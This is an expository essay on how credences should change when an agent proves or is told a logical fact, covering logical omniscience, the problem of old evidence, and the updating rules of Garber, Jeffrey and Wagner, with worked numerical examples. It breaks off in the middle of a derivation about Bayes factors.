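# How credences should change when an agent proves or is told a logical fact

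## Why standard Bayesian updating cannot represent the discovery of a logical fact

Bayesian epistemology is the part of philosophy that studies how confident a person should be in a statement and how her confidence should change when she learns something. Its textbook cases involve observation, as when astronomers see starlight bend near the sun during an eclipse and become more confident in the theory that predicted the bending.

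A person can discover a logical fact by proving it, or hear it from someone who has. She might learn, for example, that one statement entails another, meaning that the first cannot be true unless the second is. She then has good reason to change her confidence in the statements involved. The standard Bayesian rules cannot describe that change, because they assume that she was certain of every logical truth from the start. Philosophers have proposed several replacements, which differ on what her new degrees of confidence should be.

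### The standard rules

A *credence* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures someone's degree of confidence in a statement. Credences are usually interpreted through bets. In an example from Pettigrew's *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020), a person with credence 0.7 in rain tomorrow should be willing to pay any price below $7 for a bet that pays $10 if it rains.

*Probabilism* is the norm that credences obey the axioms of probability. Writing P(A) for a person's credence in A, the axioms are:

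- P(A) ≥ 0 for every statement A;
- P(T) = 1 for every logical truth T;
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both be true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* shows how an agent whose credences violate the probability axioms can lose money whatever happens. An agent with credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if A is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if A is false. Exactly one bet pays out, so she spends $105 to receive $100 and loses $5 either way.

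The axioms also constrain credences in logically related statements. Suppose p entails q. Then "p and not-q" is a contradiction and has credence 0, so P(p) = P(p and q). Since q is true whenever "p and q" is, P(q) is at least as high as P(p). Someone whose credences obey the axioms is therefore certain of every logical truth and at least as confident in a consequence as in what entails it. Philosophers call this condition *logical omniscience*.

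Probabilism governs credences at a single time. For change over time the standard norm is *conditionalization*, which uses credences held on a supposition. The credence in X conditional on E is

P(X | E) = P(X and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is above 0.

On learning E for certain, and nothing more, the agent adopts as her new credence in each statement her old credence in it conditional on E:

P′(X) = P(X | E).

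If an agent learns that a fair die has landed on an even number, her credence in a six goes from 1/6 to 1/3. She lowers her credences in the three odd outcomes to 0 and multiplies the other three by the same factor, 2, so that they add up to 1.

Experience often stops short of certainty. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey described a gambler who thinks that a horse called Mudrunner does well on muddy courses. She looks at a very cloudy sky and becomes more confident, though not certain, that the course will be muddy. *Jeffrey conditionalization* covers such cases. If experience moves the credence in E to some value e, then

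P′(X) = P(X | E) × e + P(X | not-E) × (1 − e).

Suppose the gambler's credence that Mudrunner will win is 0.8 conditional on mud and 0.2 conditional on a dry course. If seeing the sky raises her credence in mud from 0.3 to 0.9, her credence in a win rises from 0.38 to 0.74.

The formula depends on an assumption with a name of its own. *Rigidity* is the requirement that credences conditional on what is learned do not change in the learning:

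P′(X | E) = P(X | E) and P′(X | not-E) = P(X | not-E).

In the gambler's case, the 0.8 and the 0.2 stay the same because the sky is evidence about whether there will be mud, not about how the horse runs in it. If an agent's new credences obey the probability axioms and satisfy rigidity, they follow Jeffrey's formula. Ordinary conditionalization is the special case in which e is 1.

### Why learning a logical truth changes nothing

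Now let T be a logical truth and H any statement at all. Probabilism gives P(T) = 1, so not-T has credence 0, and so does "H and not-T". All of the credence in H therefore lies on "H and T", which means that P(H and T) = P(H). Putting this into the definition of conditional credence gives

P(H | T) = P(H and T) / P(T) = P(H) / 1 = P(H).

Conditionalizing on a logical truth T leaves every credence unchanged, because T excludes no outcome and the scaling factor, 1/P(T), is 1. Jeffrey's rule doesn't help either. The credence in T is already 1 and cannot change without violating the probability axioms, and the ratio formula leaves credences conditional on not-T undefined, since P(not-T) is 0.

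Read literally, conditionalization applies only when an agent gets new evidence, so it would let credences change arbitrarily in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Bayesians usually rule this out by treating the absence of new evidence as the limiting case of learning a logical truth, which leaves credences unchanged. But under this rule, a week of careful calculation counts as a week in which the agent learned nothing, and changing a credence because of that calculation is forbidden just as changing it on a whim is.

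Pettigrew's example of what this leaves out is a first-year logic student who has just learned the method of truth tables. Her exercise is a formula known as Peirce's law, ((A → B) → A) → A, where the arrow means "if … then" and a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. She works through the four possible combinations of truth values:

| A | B | A → B | (A → B) → A | ((A → B) → A) → A |
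|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false | true |

The last column is true in every row, so the formula is a logical truth. Pettigrew judges that the student was not irrational to be less than certain when she began, or to grow more certain as she finished each row, and this is hard to deny. But probabilism requires her to have credence 1 in the formula before she draws the table. Finishing a row cannot raise her credence, because what she learns from it (for example, that the formula is true when A is true and B is false) is also a logical truth, which already had credence 1.

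The same problem arises in arithmetic. Dogramaci (2018), in *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, considers the statement that the trillionth digit of pi is 2. A credence of 1/10 seems rational for someone who has neither looked up the digit nor calculated it. But the digit follows from the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi, so under probabilism a person who is certain of those must already have credence 1 in the right answer and 0 in the other nine. If she calculates the digit, her credence should go from 1/10 to either 1 or 0. Standard updating cannot represent this change, because probabilism rules out her initial credence of 1/10.

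An agent without logical uncertainty also has no reason to look up a logical fact. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) describes a case in which Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson hears that the answer is on a note within easy reach. He should obviously be allowed to look. But standard decision theory represents him as already certain of the solution. It therefore implies that looking would be a mistake, since it would take a small effort and gain him nothing.

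One might hope to repair matters by simply relaxing the axioms. Elga and Rayo show why that is awkward. With no logical constraints left, a person could be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, and nobody who understands "and" can rationally be that. The natural compromise is to require only that credences respect the *obvious* entailments, in the sense that the credence in a statement never exceeds the credence in anything it obviously entails. But a long proof is a chain of obvious steps. If A₁ obviously entails A₂, A₂ obviously entails A₃, and so on up to Aₙ, then

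P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ … ≤ P(Aₙ),

and the agent has respected the entailment from A₁ to Aₙ, however remote it is. As long as a single set of credences must respect every obvious step at once, the compromise collapses back into the full demand. It does not follow that every weaker norm fails. Elga and Rayo go on to give one person several sets of credences for different circumstances, and other authors restrict the constraint to relations that the person has actually recognised. Either way the repair has to say something about what a person has worked out so far, which the standard axioms leave out.

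### Proving, being told and noticing

Learning a logical fact can mean at least three different things, and a rule that handles one of them may not handle the others.

The student who works through the truth table herself *proves* the fact, so she ends up with the grounds for it as well as the conclusion.

The student might instead *be told* that Peirce's law is a logical truth. Pettigrew imagines a logic tutor whose word makes her certain of this. The tutor's remark is an observable event, and she may well have had a credence below 1 that he would make it. Conditionalizing on the remark can therefore change her opinion of the tutor, but not her credence in Peirce's law, which under probabilism was already 1. Testimony also usually leaves more room for doubt than a finished proof, since tutors make mistakes, though a student can make one in her truth table too.

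*Noticing* is the least familiar of the three. Suppose a person has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, and then notices that C is the sentence "A or B". On Pettigrew's description, she had no prior credence in any statement that C is the disjunction of A and B, because the question had never come up. Conditionalization needs a statement E with a prior credence P(E), so even a Bayesian who allowed credences below 1 in logical truths could not apply it here. Yet her credences in A, B and C may now be plainly incoherent and need correcting.

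### The common example

One numerical case will serve to compare the rules. An agent has credences in two statements, p and q, and so far sees no logical connection between them. One may think of p as a physical theory and of q as a claim about what a certain instrument will record, which follows from the theory only by a long derivation. Her credences in the four combinations are:

| | q | not-q | total |
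|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| not-p | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |

An agent has credences P(p) = 0.6 and P(q) = 0.4. She treats p and q as independent, so her credence in q is 0.4 whether she supposes p true or false. She then discovers that p entails q.

She now knows that "p and not-q" is impossible, but she has 0.36 of her credence on it. Her credence in p is also higher than her credence in q, even though p cannot be true without q. At her old credences she would accept two bets that together are certain to lose money. She would pay $60 for a bet that returns $100 if p is true, and $60 for a bet that returns $100 if q is false. If p and q are both true or both false, one bet pays and she loses $20. If p is false and q is true, neither pays and she loses $120. She would come out ahead only if p were true and q false, which she has just found to be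 impossible.

Every rule must therefore end with the credence in p no higher than the credence in q, but there are many ways to meet that requirement. Suppose that she keeps her other three entries and only adds to them. If she moves the whole 0.36 to "p and q", she ends with 0.6 in p and 0.76 in q, so her credence in the theory is unchanged and her credence in the prediction rises. If she moves it to "neither", she ends with 0.24 in p and 0.4 in q, so her credence in the theory falls and her credence in the prediction is unchanged. She could also divide the 0.36 among the three entries, or alter those entries as well. All of these results obey the axioms. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, proposes a norm for this situation. A person who can know that p is not true without q must raise her credence in q or lower her credence in p until the credence in p is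 no higher. The norm does not settle which of the two should change.

Ordinary conditionalization does not settle the question. The agent could try conditionalizing on the statement "not both p and not-q", in which her credence is 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.64. But p entails q, so this statement is a logical truth, and probabilism required her to have credence 1 in it from the beginning. An agent who starts at 0.64 already departs from the standard theory. The rival rules disagree about, among other things, whether she may still update as if the statement were ordinary evidence.

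There are four families of rules. Daniel Garber's rule adds the sentence "p logically implies q" to the agent's stock of statements, and she conditionalizes on it. Under Richard Jeffrey's rule, she goes back to an earlier credence function and revises it in light of the discovery. Under Ian Hacking's rule, which Pettigrew extends, logically impossible combinations stay open until the agent rules them out, and she updates by eliminating them. Sinan Dogramaci and Julia Staffel treat reasoning as a way of changing credences that has its own norms and needs no new evidence.

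A logical inductor, a construction from mathematical logic, is a sequence of prices on logical sentences that change as proofs come in and that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan 2016) introduces the idea with the example of a remote digit of pi.

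## Conditionalizing on a sentence that states the implication: Garber's rule

### The problem of old evidence

By 1915 astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the sun, advances slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity could explain. That year Albert Einstein showed that his new theory, general relativity, accounts for the discrepancy, and he took this as an important confirmation of the theory. According to *Putting on the Garber Style?* (Howson 2017), practically all physicists regard the explanation of Mercury's orbit as the most powerful of the theory's three early tests.

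In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that Bayesians cannot make sense of this. On their usual account, evidence E *confirms* a hypothesis H for some person when P(H | E) is greater than P(H). Let H be general relativity and E the anomalous motion of Mercury. A scientist in 1915 was already certain of E, so P(E) = 1. Conditionalizing on E then changes nothing, just as with a logical truth, so P(H | E) = P(H). On this account, evidence that a scientist already has cannot raise her credence in a new theory, yet Copernicus argued from observations made over millennia, and Newton from laws that Kepler had already established. Philosophers call this the *problem of old evidence*.

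One might reply that Mercury's motion would have raised people's credence in general relativity if they had not already known of it. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, accepts some version of this reply as an explanation of why the motion still counts as good evidence, though physicists have long known of it. But he thinks it does not explain what happened in 1915, when Einstein's confidence in his theory actually rose. The reply also depends on credences that nobody ever had. Eells (1990), in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, observes that a scientist who lacked the evidence might never have formulated the theory. If knowing the evidence had once saved her life, then without it she would have no credences at all.

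Garber's own answer is that Einstein did learn something new in 1915, namely that general relativity entails E. If a scientist builds a theory to account for E, and knows from the start that it will, then her initial credence in the theory already reflects the fit, and E should not raise it further. The puzzle arises only when she discovers the connection later. A logically omniscient agent would know the connection from the start, so Garber traces the problem of old evidence to the assumption of logical omniscience. He also objects to that assumption more generally, writing that it should be no more irrational not to know the least prime number above one million than not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

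Garber considers two ways to represent such a discovery. In the first, suggested by the statistician I. J. Good, an agent who learns that H entails E sets her credence in E conditional on H to 1, then restores coherence as best she can. Garber objects that this leaves her free to raise, lower or keep her credence in H, the same freedom that left the common example unsettled. It also doesn't help with the Mercury case, because if P(E) = 1, then P(E | H) is already 1 and she has nothing to adjust.

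Garber therefore prefers conditionalization. He writes "H ⊢ E" for the sentence "H logically implies E", and proposes that an agent who learns it should adopt the credences

P′(X) = P(X | H ⊢ E).

Garber's rule gives the agent a new credence in every statement X, and it treats logical and empirical discoveries alike. But it changes her credences only if her earlier credence in "H ⊢ E" was below 1, which the standard theory forbids whenever the implication holds.

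### A language with implication sentences

The standard theory forbids this credence because it counts anything that holds in every logically possible world as a logical truth. Garber suggests a more modest use of the theory, which he compares to a hand-held calculator into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter to her current problem. Some Bayesians have instead imagined a scientific robot with credences in every sentence that science could ever need.

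Garber starts with a basic language that contains *atoms*, which are sentences without internal structure, and every compound of them formed with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". He then adds a new atom "A ⊢ B" for every pair of sentences A and B in the basic language, and forms the compounds again. These new atoms are the implication sentences. The turnstile "⊢" cannot occur inside another turnstile, so the language has no sentence stating that an implication itself implies something.

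An agent who treats "H ⊢ E" as an atom still knows what it means. She uses that meaning to decide how confident to be in it and whether a piece of mathematics has established it. But the constraints that the probability axioms place on her credences do not depend on that meaning, just as they do not depend on the meaning of "the course will be muddy".

A possible state of the world is now an assignment of "true" or "false" to the atoms. Since "H ⊢ E" is an atom, some states make it false. A bet against it therefore wins in some states, so an agent can accept one without being sure to lose. She can obey all the probability axioms and still be uncertain whether H implies E. The only logical truths that must have credence 1 are the tautologies of the enlarged language, meaning the sentences that are true on every row of a truth table.

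So far, nothing distinguishes "A ⊢ B" from any other atom. Garber adds one requirement to tie it to implication. Logicians call the step from A and "A implies B" to B *modus ponens*, and an agent who understands implication should be able to take it. The modus ponens condition, which Garber labels (K*), is

P(A and B and A ⊢ B) = P(A and A ⊢ B).

In other words, her credence in the combination of A, "A ⊢ B" and not-B is 0. So if she is certain that A implies B, she is certain that A is not true without B. If she is certain that A implies each of two incompatible statements, her credence in A is 0.

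Garber proves that the modus ponens condition does not bring back logical omniscience. There is a credence function on the enlarged language that satisfies the axioms and this condition and gives every implication sentence a credence strictly between 0 and 1, except those in which A is a tautology and B a contradiction, which get 0.

The proof starts from credences on the basic language that give 0 only to contradictions. If A is neither a tautology nor a contradiction, we can treat "A ⊢ B" as if it were the sentence "not-A". The credence in "A and A ⊢ B" is then the credence in "A and not-A", which is 0, so both sides of the modus ponens condition are 0. If A is a tautology and B is not, we can treat "A ⊢ B" as B. In the remaining cases, where A is a contradiction or A and B are both tautologies, we can treat "A ⊢ B" as any atom of the basic language.

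Oddly, when B follows from A by truth tables alone, the agent must be certain of the tautology "if A then B" but may doubt "A ⊢ B". Garber replies that one can be certain that a conditional is true without being certain that it is a logical truth. Anyone who dislikes this result can require certainty in "A ⊢ B" whenever "if A then B" is a tautology. Garber expects this requirement to make little difference, because the implications that interest scientists usually depend on much more than truth tables.

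### The common example

Let L be the sentence "p ⊢ q". To apply Garber's rule to the agent of the common example, with credence 0.6 in p and 0.4 in q, we need her credence in L and in its combinations with p and q. Suppose that her credence in L is 0.2, divided as follows:

| | L | not-L | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| p and not-q | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| not-p and q | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
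| neither | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |

The totals on the right are her credences from the common example. The modus ponens condition requires the 0 in the L column. The other entries in that column are assumptions about her, and where an agent should get them is a serious question.

When she discovers that p entails q, she sets the not-L column to 0 and divides the L column by 0.2. Her new credences are 0.75 in "p and q", 0.15 in "not-p and q" and 0.10 in "neither". Her credence in the theory p rises from 0.6 to 0.75, and her credence in the prediction q rises from 0.4 to 0.9. Her credence in p no longer exceeds her credence in q, as the entailment requires.

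It may seem strange that p should gain from a discovery that rules out one of the two ways in which p could be true. But the agent has learned more than that "p and not-q" is false. She has learned L, and she thought L more likely if p is true (0.15/0.6 = 0.25) than if p is false (0.05/0.4 = 0.125). Garber points out that this comparison is decisive in general. Learning "H ⊢ E" raises the credence in H exactly when

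P(H ⊢ E | H) > P(H ⊢ E | not-H).

We can use the same numbers to see how the rule treats old evidence. Suppose she reads the instrument first and finds that q is true. She considers p and q independent, so her credence in p stays at 0.6. When she later does the derivation, her credence in p rises to 0.15/0.18, or about 0.83. If she does the derivation first, her credence in p rises to 0.75, and the reading then raises it to the same 0.83. In the Mercury case the observation came first, so the whole increase came with the derivation.

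### When the discovery must raise credence in the theory

The increase in her credence in p depended on how she had divided her 0.2 credence in L. Suppose she had instead put 0.04 on "p and q", 0.06 on "not-p and q" and 0.10 on "neither". She would still satisfy the axioms and the modus ponens condition, and her total credences in the four combinations could be the same as before. But her credence in p would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 when she learned L.

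Garber does prove a result about old evidence. Apart from a few pairs of sentences with simple truth-functional connections, any choice of credences strictly between 0 and 1 for H and for "H ⊢ E" is compatible with infinitely many credence functions with P(E) = 1 on which learning "H ⊢ E" raises the credence in H. In his example, it rises from 0.4 to 0.75. The theorem establishes that the increase is possible, but as Garber notes, the same construction also yields credence functions on which the credence in H falls or stays the same.

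Learning that a theory implies a known fact should not always raise one's credence in the theory. Jeffrey (1983), in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, imagines a theory of acupuncture that turns out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift, an unrelated physical effect. This should not make anyone more confident in the theory, because the theory is probably inconsistent and therefore implies everything.

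What separates Newton from the acupuncturist, in Jeffrey's view, is that Newton thought his theory ought to have something true to imply about the tides. Working with suggestions from David Lewis, John Etchemendy and Calvin Normore, Jeffrey turned this into a theorem. Eells states it in a simplified form, and Howson credits a later refinement by John Earman, from 1992, with the result that Garber had lacked. Write L for "H ⊢ E" and M for "H ⊢ not-E". The assumptions are:

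- P(E) = 1 and P(H) > 0;
- L and M both have credence above 0, and the agent is certain that they are not both true;
- the modus ponens condition holds;
- P(H | L or M) ≥ P(H), so that learning merely that H implies something on the matter, true or false, would not make her less confident in H.

Then P(H | L) > P(H). The proof takes four steps.

1. By the modus ponens condition, P(H and M) = P(H and not-E and M). This is 0, because not-E has credence 0.
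2. The credence in "H and (L or M)" is therefore just P(H and L).
3. Multiplying the last assumption by P(L or M) gives P(H and L) ≥ P(H) × P(L or M).
4. L and M exclude each other and M has positive credence, so P(L or M) is greater than P(L). Hence P(H and L) > P(H) × P(L), and dividing by P(L) gives the result.

If H implied not-E, that would refute H, because E is true. So if learning that H implies either E or not-E does not lower the agent's credence in H, learning that H implies E must raise it.

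Jeffrey's original version uses a set of competing statements on a subject, one of which is true, instead of E and not-E. The agent learns that H implies the true one. This version is more general because the agent does not need to know which statement is true. Newton, for example, could be confident that his theory would imply the truth about the tides before he had found out what the tides do.

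In the common example, neither version guarantees an increase in the agent's credence in p, because her credence in q is 0.4. Learning L may lower her credence in p, as it did under the second division of the 0.2. The simplified theorem can apply once she has read the instrument and is certain of q.

### Is the extra assumption reasonable?

Eells accepts all the assumptions except the last, which he thinks often fails. The more a theory implies about the world, the more chances it has to be wrong. He imagines an investigator who suspects that Einstein's equations have precise consequences for Mercury's orbit, has not worked them out, and doubts that they would match the observations. Learning only that such consequences exist would lower this person's credence in the theory, while learning that they match the observations would raise it sharply.

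He also gives a numerical argument. Suppose the agent has no idea which way the calculation will come out, so her credences in L and M are equal, and her credence in H is 0.6. Since H cannot be true if M is, her credence in H given "L or M" is half of P(H | L) and cannot be above 0.5, so she cannot satisfy the last assumption. To satisfy it, she must either think L considerably more likely than M or have little confidence in H. Eells remarks that such an agent sounds like someone who designed the theory to explain E, and in that case there was no old-evidence problem to solve.

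The common example shows that the assumption is not necessary either. After the agent reads the instrument, her credences are 0.6 in p, 0.45 in L and 0.375 in "p and L". If her credence in M, "p ⊢ not-q", is 0.30, then her credence in p given "L or M" is 0.375/0.75 = 0.5. This is below 0.6, so the assumption fails, but learning L still raises her credence in p to 0.83.

Eells concludes that whether discovering an implication supports a theory depends on what the theory and the evidence are about and on what else the agent believes, so Bayesians should not look for one general condition. This seems right, and Garber can accept it. Bayesians have no general theorem listing which observations support which hypotheses, and they do not usually consider this a defect in conditionalization.

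Others have kept looking for a general condition. In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson proposed one that requires neither certainty about E nor a strict logical implication. They replace "H ⊢ E" with two statements. X is the statement that H is a satisfactory explanation of E, and Y is the statement that H's nearest competitor is one. They assume that

- P(H | X and not-Y) > P(H | not-X and not-Y);
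- P(H | X and not-Y) > P(H | not-X and Y);
- P(H | X and Y) > P(H | not-X and Y);
- P(H | X and Y) ≥ P(H | not-X and not-Y).

It follows that P(H | X) > P(H), provided that all four combinations of X and Y have nonzero credence. P(H | X) is a weighted average of P(H | X & Y) and P(H | X & not-Y), and P(H | not-X) is a weighted average of P(H | not-X & Y) and P(H | not-X & not-Y). Each of the first two credences is at least as high as each of the last two, and only one of the four comparisons allows a tie. So P(H | X) exceeds P(H | not-X), and P(H) lies between them.

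These conditions apply to more cases than Jeffrey's, since theories often explain evidence without entailing it. They also come close to assuming the result they are used to prove. An agent who satisfies all four already considers H at least as credible when it explains E as when it does not, whether or not its competitor explains E. Howson adds that if general standards of explanation belong to the agent's background knowledge, then X follows from that knowledge whenever it is true, so a coherent agent would be certain of it from the start. Logical omniscience would then prevent the agent from learning X, just as it prevented the agent from learning "H ⊢ E". *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* concludes that this proposal and a similar one by Jan Sprenger are either "unsound or under-motivated".

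In *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, Eva and Hartmann (2019) write that philosophers regard none of the existing solutions to the problem of old evidence as definitive. They propose that old evidence confirms a hypothesis when we become more confident that the hypothesis is the *only* way of accounting for that evidence.

### How much the turnstile means

Garber's theorems apply to any sentence that satisfies the modus ponens condition, and many sentences besides "H implies E" satisfy it, including "H and E", which Garber mentions. If the agent in the common example understood L in that sense, learning it would make her certain of both p and q. In the proof that sentences of the form "A implies B" can have intermediate credences, most of them are interpreted as "not-A". The condition also doesn't require the agent to respect basic facts about implication. For instance, she may be more confident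 that A implies B and B implies C than that A implies C. Garber says that one can add such requirements, but each one restricts her credences further and brings her closer to omniscience.

van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, regards this as a failure of the whole solution. Any stubborn Bayesian could insist that Einstein must have conditionalized on *something* in 1915 and give it a name. Garber's advance was supposed to lie in identifying what it was. Modus ponens is "less than minimal" for this purpose, van Fraassen argues, and he asks for a second condition that corresponds to *conditional proof*, the method of showing that A implies B by assuming A and deriving B.

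In terms of credences, the condition would be that if B is certain given A on every credence function in some suitable class, then P(A ⊢ B) = 1. The difficulty is choosing the class. Suppose it contains the credence functions the agent could reach from her present one by learning. Learning never raises a credence of 0, so if she is certain of E, she remains certain of it on all of them. E is then certain given any H, so she must already be certain that H implies E, and the problem of old evidence returns. Suppose instead that the class contains the credences she might have had if she had not known E. Then we have to say what those would have been, which was the problem with the counterfactual reply.

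Garber could widen the class to include every credence function on the language. The new condition would then require certainty only of implications that hold by truth tables, and he had already said he could accept that. But it would not determine the meaning of an implication that takes pages of calculus to establish, so van Fraassen's complaint still applies to the cases that matter most.

It is less clear how damaging the complaint is. The axioms do not fix the meaning of "the course will be muddy" either, but the gambler still understands the sentence, as her credences about muddy courses and horses show. Implication sentences differ from sentences about mud, though, because they have logical relations to other sentences in the same language. We might expect a theory of logical learning to specify which of these relations a rational person must respect. Garber requires only modus ponens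 and leaves the rest to the agent's credences.

### Omniscience about truth tables

Garber's agent is not logically omniscient, but she must be certain of every tautology in her language. Eells argues that this requires too much of her in some cases and too little in others. She must have credence 1 even in tautologies too long for any human to recognise. But "for all x, if x is F then x is F" is a trivial truth that involves quantifiers, so it is an atom in this language, and she may have any credence in it. Even in a richer language, there would still be very complicated truths she must be certain of and very simple ones she need not be.

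The logic student with her truth table for Peirce's law faces this problem. If A and B are atoms of her language, Garber's system requires her to be certain of the law, just as probabilism does. To represent her uncertainty, we would have to treat the whole formula as a single atom, which would hide the structure she is examining row by row. This is one reason to think, as Pettigrew does, that learning a new implication sentence is not the only kind of logical learning.

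Eells finds a related anomaly even among implications. Suppose that a theory and a piece of evidence each have a complicated truth-functional structure, but the agent's language treats both as atoms. She may then be uncertain whether the theory implies the evidence. But if two other sentences in her language have the same structures spelled out, she must be certain that the first is not true without the second. It is hard to see why someone who grasps the connection in one case should miss an identical one in the other. Howson calls this "selective blindness".

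Eells thinks that a rational person must recognise simple logical facts but need not recognise complex ones. Alternatively, rationality might come in degrees that depend on the complexity of the facts a person can recognise. He gives no measure of complexity, so the suggestion does not yield a rule.

### Whether the implication or the evidence does the confirming

Howson has a more basic objection. One can translate "H ⊢ E" into a statement of arithmetic, by a method due to Kurt Gödel, so if it is true, it is true for purely arithmetical reasons. Howson finds it bizarre that such a statement should confirm a theory about planets. On his view, Einstein's discovery explains why people became more confident in general relativity, but the evidence that confirmed the theory was Mercury's orbit. He notes that causing someone to believe a theory more strongly is not enough to confirm it, since a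 drug might do the same.

The common example suggests a partial answer. Learning L raises the agent's credence in p from 0.6 to 0.83 if she has read the instrument and found q true, and lowers it from 0.6 to 0 if she has found q false. The arithmetical fact is the same in both cases, and its effect depends entirely on the observation. So under Garber's rule the observation helps determine her new credence, although it appears in the rule only as something she is already certain of.

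Howson wants Mercury's motion itself to count as evidence. He compares how strongly one should expect the motion if general relativity is true with how strongly one should expect it if the theory is false, using probabilities on which the motion is not already certain. Discovering that the theory entails the motion then justifies greater confidence in the theory because it corrects the first expectation. Jeffrey, who had done much to complete Garber's account, later moved in a similar direction. He replaced conditionalizing on implication sentences with a rule that revises the credences held before E became certain.

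## Revising an earlier credence function: Jeffrey's and Wagner's rule for new explanations

Suppose the agent in the common example reads the instrument before she does any logic. She becomes certain of q, and her credences are now 0.6 in "p and q" and 0.4 in "not-p and q". If she then discovers that p entails q, she has no credence left in "p and not-q" to correct. Under Richard Jeffrey's later rule, she returns to the credences she had before she knew q, corrects those, and then takes account of q again.

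In *Probability reparation* (1995), Jeffrey expanded a few pages of his 1992 book *Probability and the Art of Judgment* and credited discussions with the philosopher Lyle Zynda. He returned to the subject in *Subjective Probability: The Real Thing* (2004), his last book, according to Fitelson's review, *Subjective Probability* (2005).

### Moving credence and deleting it

In the form in which philosophers usually report it, *reparation* has three steps:

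1. Take the agent's credences from before she knew the evidence E. Call them a in "H and E", b in "H and not-E", c in "not-H and E" and d in "neither".
2. On discovering that H entails E, move all of b to "H and E". The credence in H stays at a + b.
3. Conditionalize on E.

Without the discovery, her credence in H after learning E would be a/(a + c). With it, her credence is (a + b)/(a + b + c), which is higher whenever b and c are both above 0.

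It matters that step 2 moves b, because deleting it would not raise her credence in H. If she deleted b and scaled up the other three entries, the ratio of a to c would stay the same, so conditionalizing on E would bring her back to a/(a + c). Moving b does raise her credence in H, which matches the description of Jeffrey's method in Wagner (1997), *Old Evidence and New Explanation*, as increasing the probability of H when someone discovers that H implies previously known evidence.

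The two operations give these results in the common example:

| | earlier credences | move 0.36 | move, then learn q | delete 0.36 | delete, then learn q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.375 | 0.60 |
| p and not-q | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not-p and q | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| neither | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| total for p | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.375 | 0.60 |
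| total for q | 0.40 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |

Deletion lowers her credence in p to 0.375, and observing q only raises it back to its earlier value. She deletes a possibility that observing q would have ruled out anyway.

Step 2 reverses the pattern of Jeffrey conditionalization. In the muddy racecourse case, the gambler's credence in mud changed while her credences conditional on mud stayed fixed. Here the credences in H and not-H stay fixed, and the credence in E conditional on H rises to 1. Rigidity with respect to E fails, as it should, because the agent has just learned something about how H bears on E.

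The agent's *odds* on p, her credence in p divided by her credence in its negation, rise from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 0.60/0.16 = 3.75, a factor of 2.5. That factor is 1/0.4, where 0.4 is her earlier credence in q supposing p false. The less she expected q if the theory were false, the more her odds on the theory rise when she learns that it entails q. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) cites a 1992 analysis by William Jefferys and James Berger, in which Mercury's motion favours general relativity over Newton's theory by about 30 to 1. By that figure, a physicist who considered only those two theories, and who would otherwise have given general relativity a credence of 0.1, should raise it to about 0.77.

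### Uncertain evidence and partial explanations

Scientists are rarely fully certain of their evidence, and theories often make a result likely without entailing it. Wagner extends Jeffrey's method to both cases. On his account, a hypothesis H becomes more probable when the evidence E already has a sufficiently high probability and someone then discovers, "quite apart from this", that H makes E sufficiently more probable than not-H does.

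The extension requires a measure of how strongly the old evidence bore on E, so that the agent can apply that evidence again to her corrected credences. Wagner, in *Old Evidence and New Explanation III*, uses Bayes factors as this measure. The *Bayes factor* for E in an episode of learning is the odds on E afterwards divided by the odds on E before. Wagner's *uniformity principle* requires the same learning to have the same Bayes factor, whatever the agent's credences were beforehand.

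Suppose the agent gets only a blurred view of the instrument, which raises her credence in q from 0.4 to 0.8. Her odds on q go from 2/3 to 4, so the Bayes factor is 6. She had treated p and q as independent, so her credence in p stays at 0.6. Then she discovers that p entails q. She returns to her credences from before the observation and moves the 0.36 she had given to "p and not q" to "p and q". This gives her 0.60 in "p and q", 0 in "p and not q", 0.16 in "q and not p", and 0.24 in "neither p nor q". She then reapplies the blurred view by multiplying the entries in which q is true by 6, which gives 3.60, 0, 0.96 and 0.24, and dividing all four by their sum, 4.80. Her credence in p is now 0.75 and her credence in q is 0.95.

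The instrument looked the same with or without the correction, which is a good reason to keep the factor of 6, whatever final credence in q results. If she instead took the blurred view to set her credence in q to 0.8 again, Jeffrey's formula would put p at about 0.63. But after the correction her credence in q is already 0.76 because of p alone, so this would treat the blurred view as almost no evidence.

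We can also work out when H gains. Let B be the Bayes factor for E, and let x and y be the earlier function's credences in E conditional on H and on not-H. Reapplying the evidence multiplies the odds on H by

(1 + (B − 1)x) / (1 + (B − 1)y).

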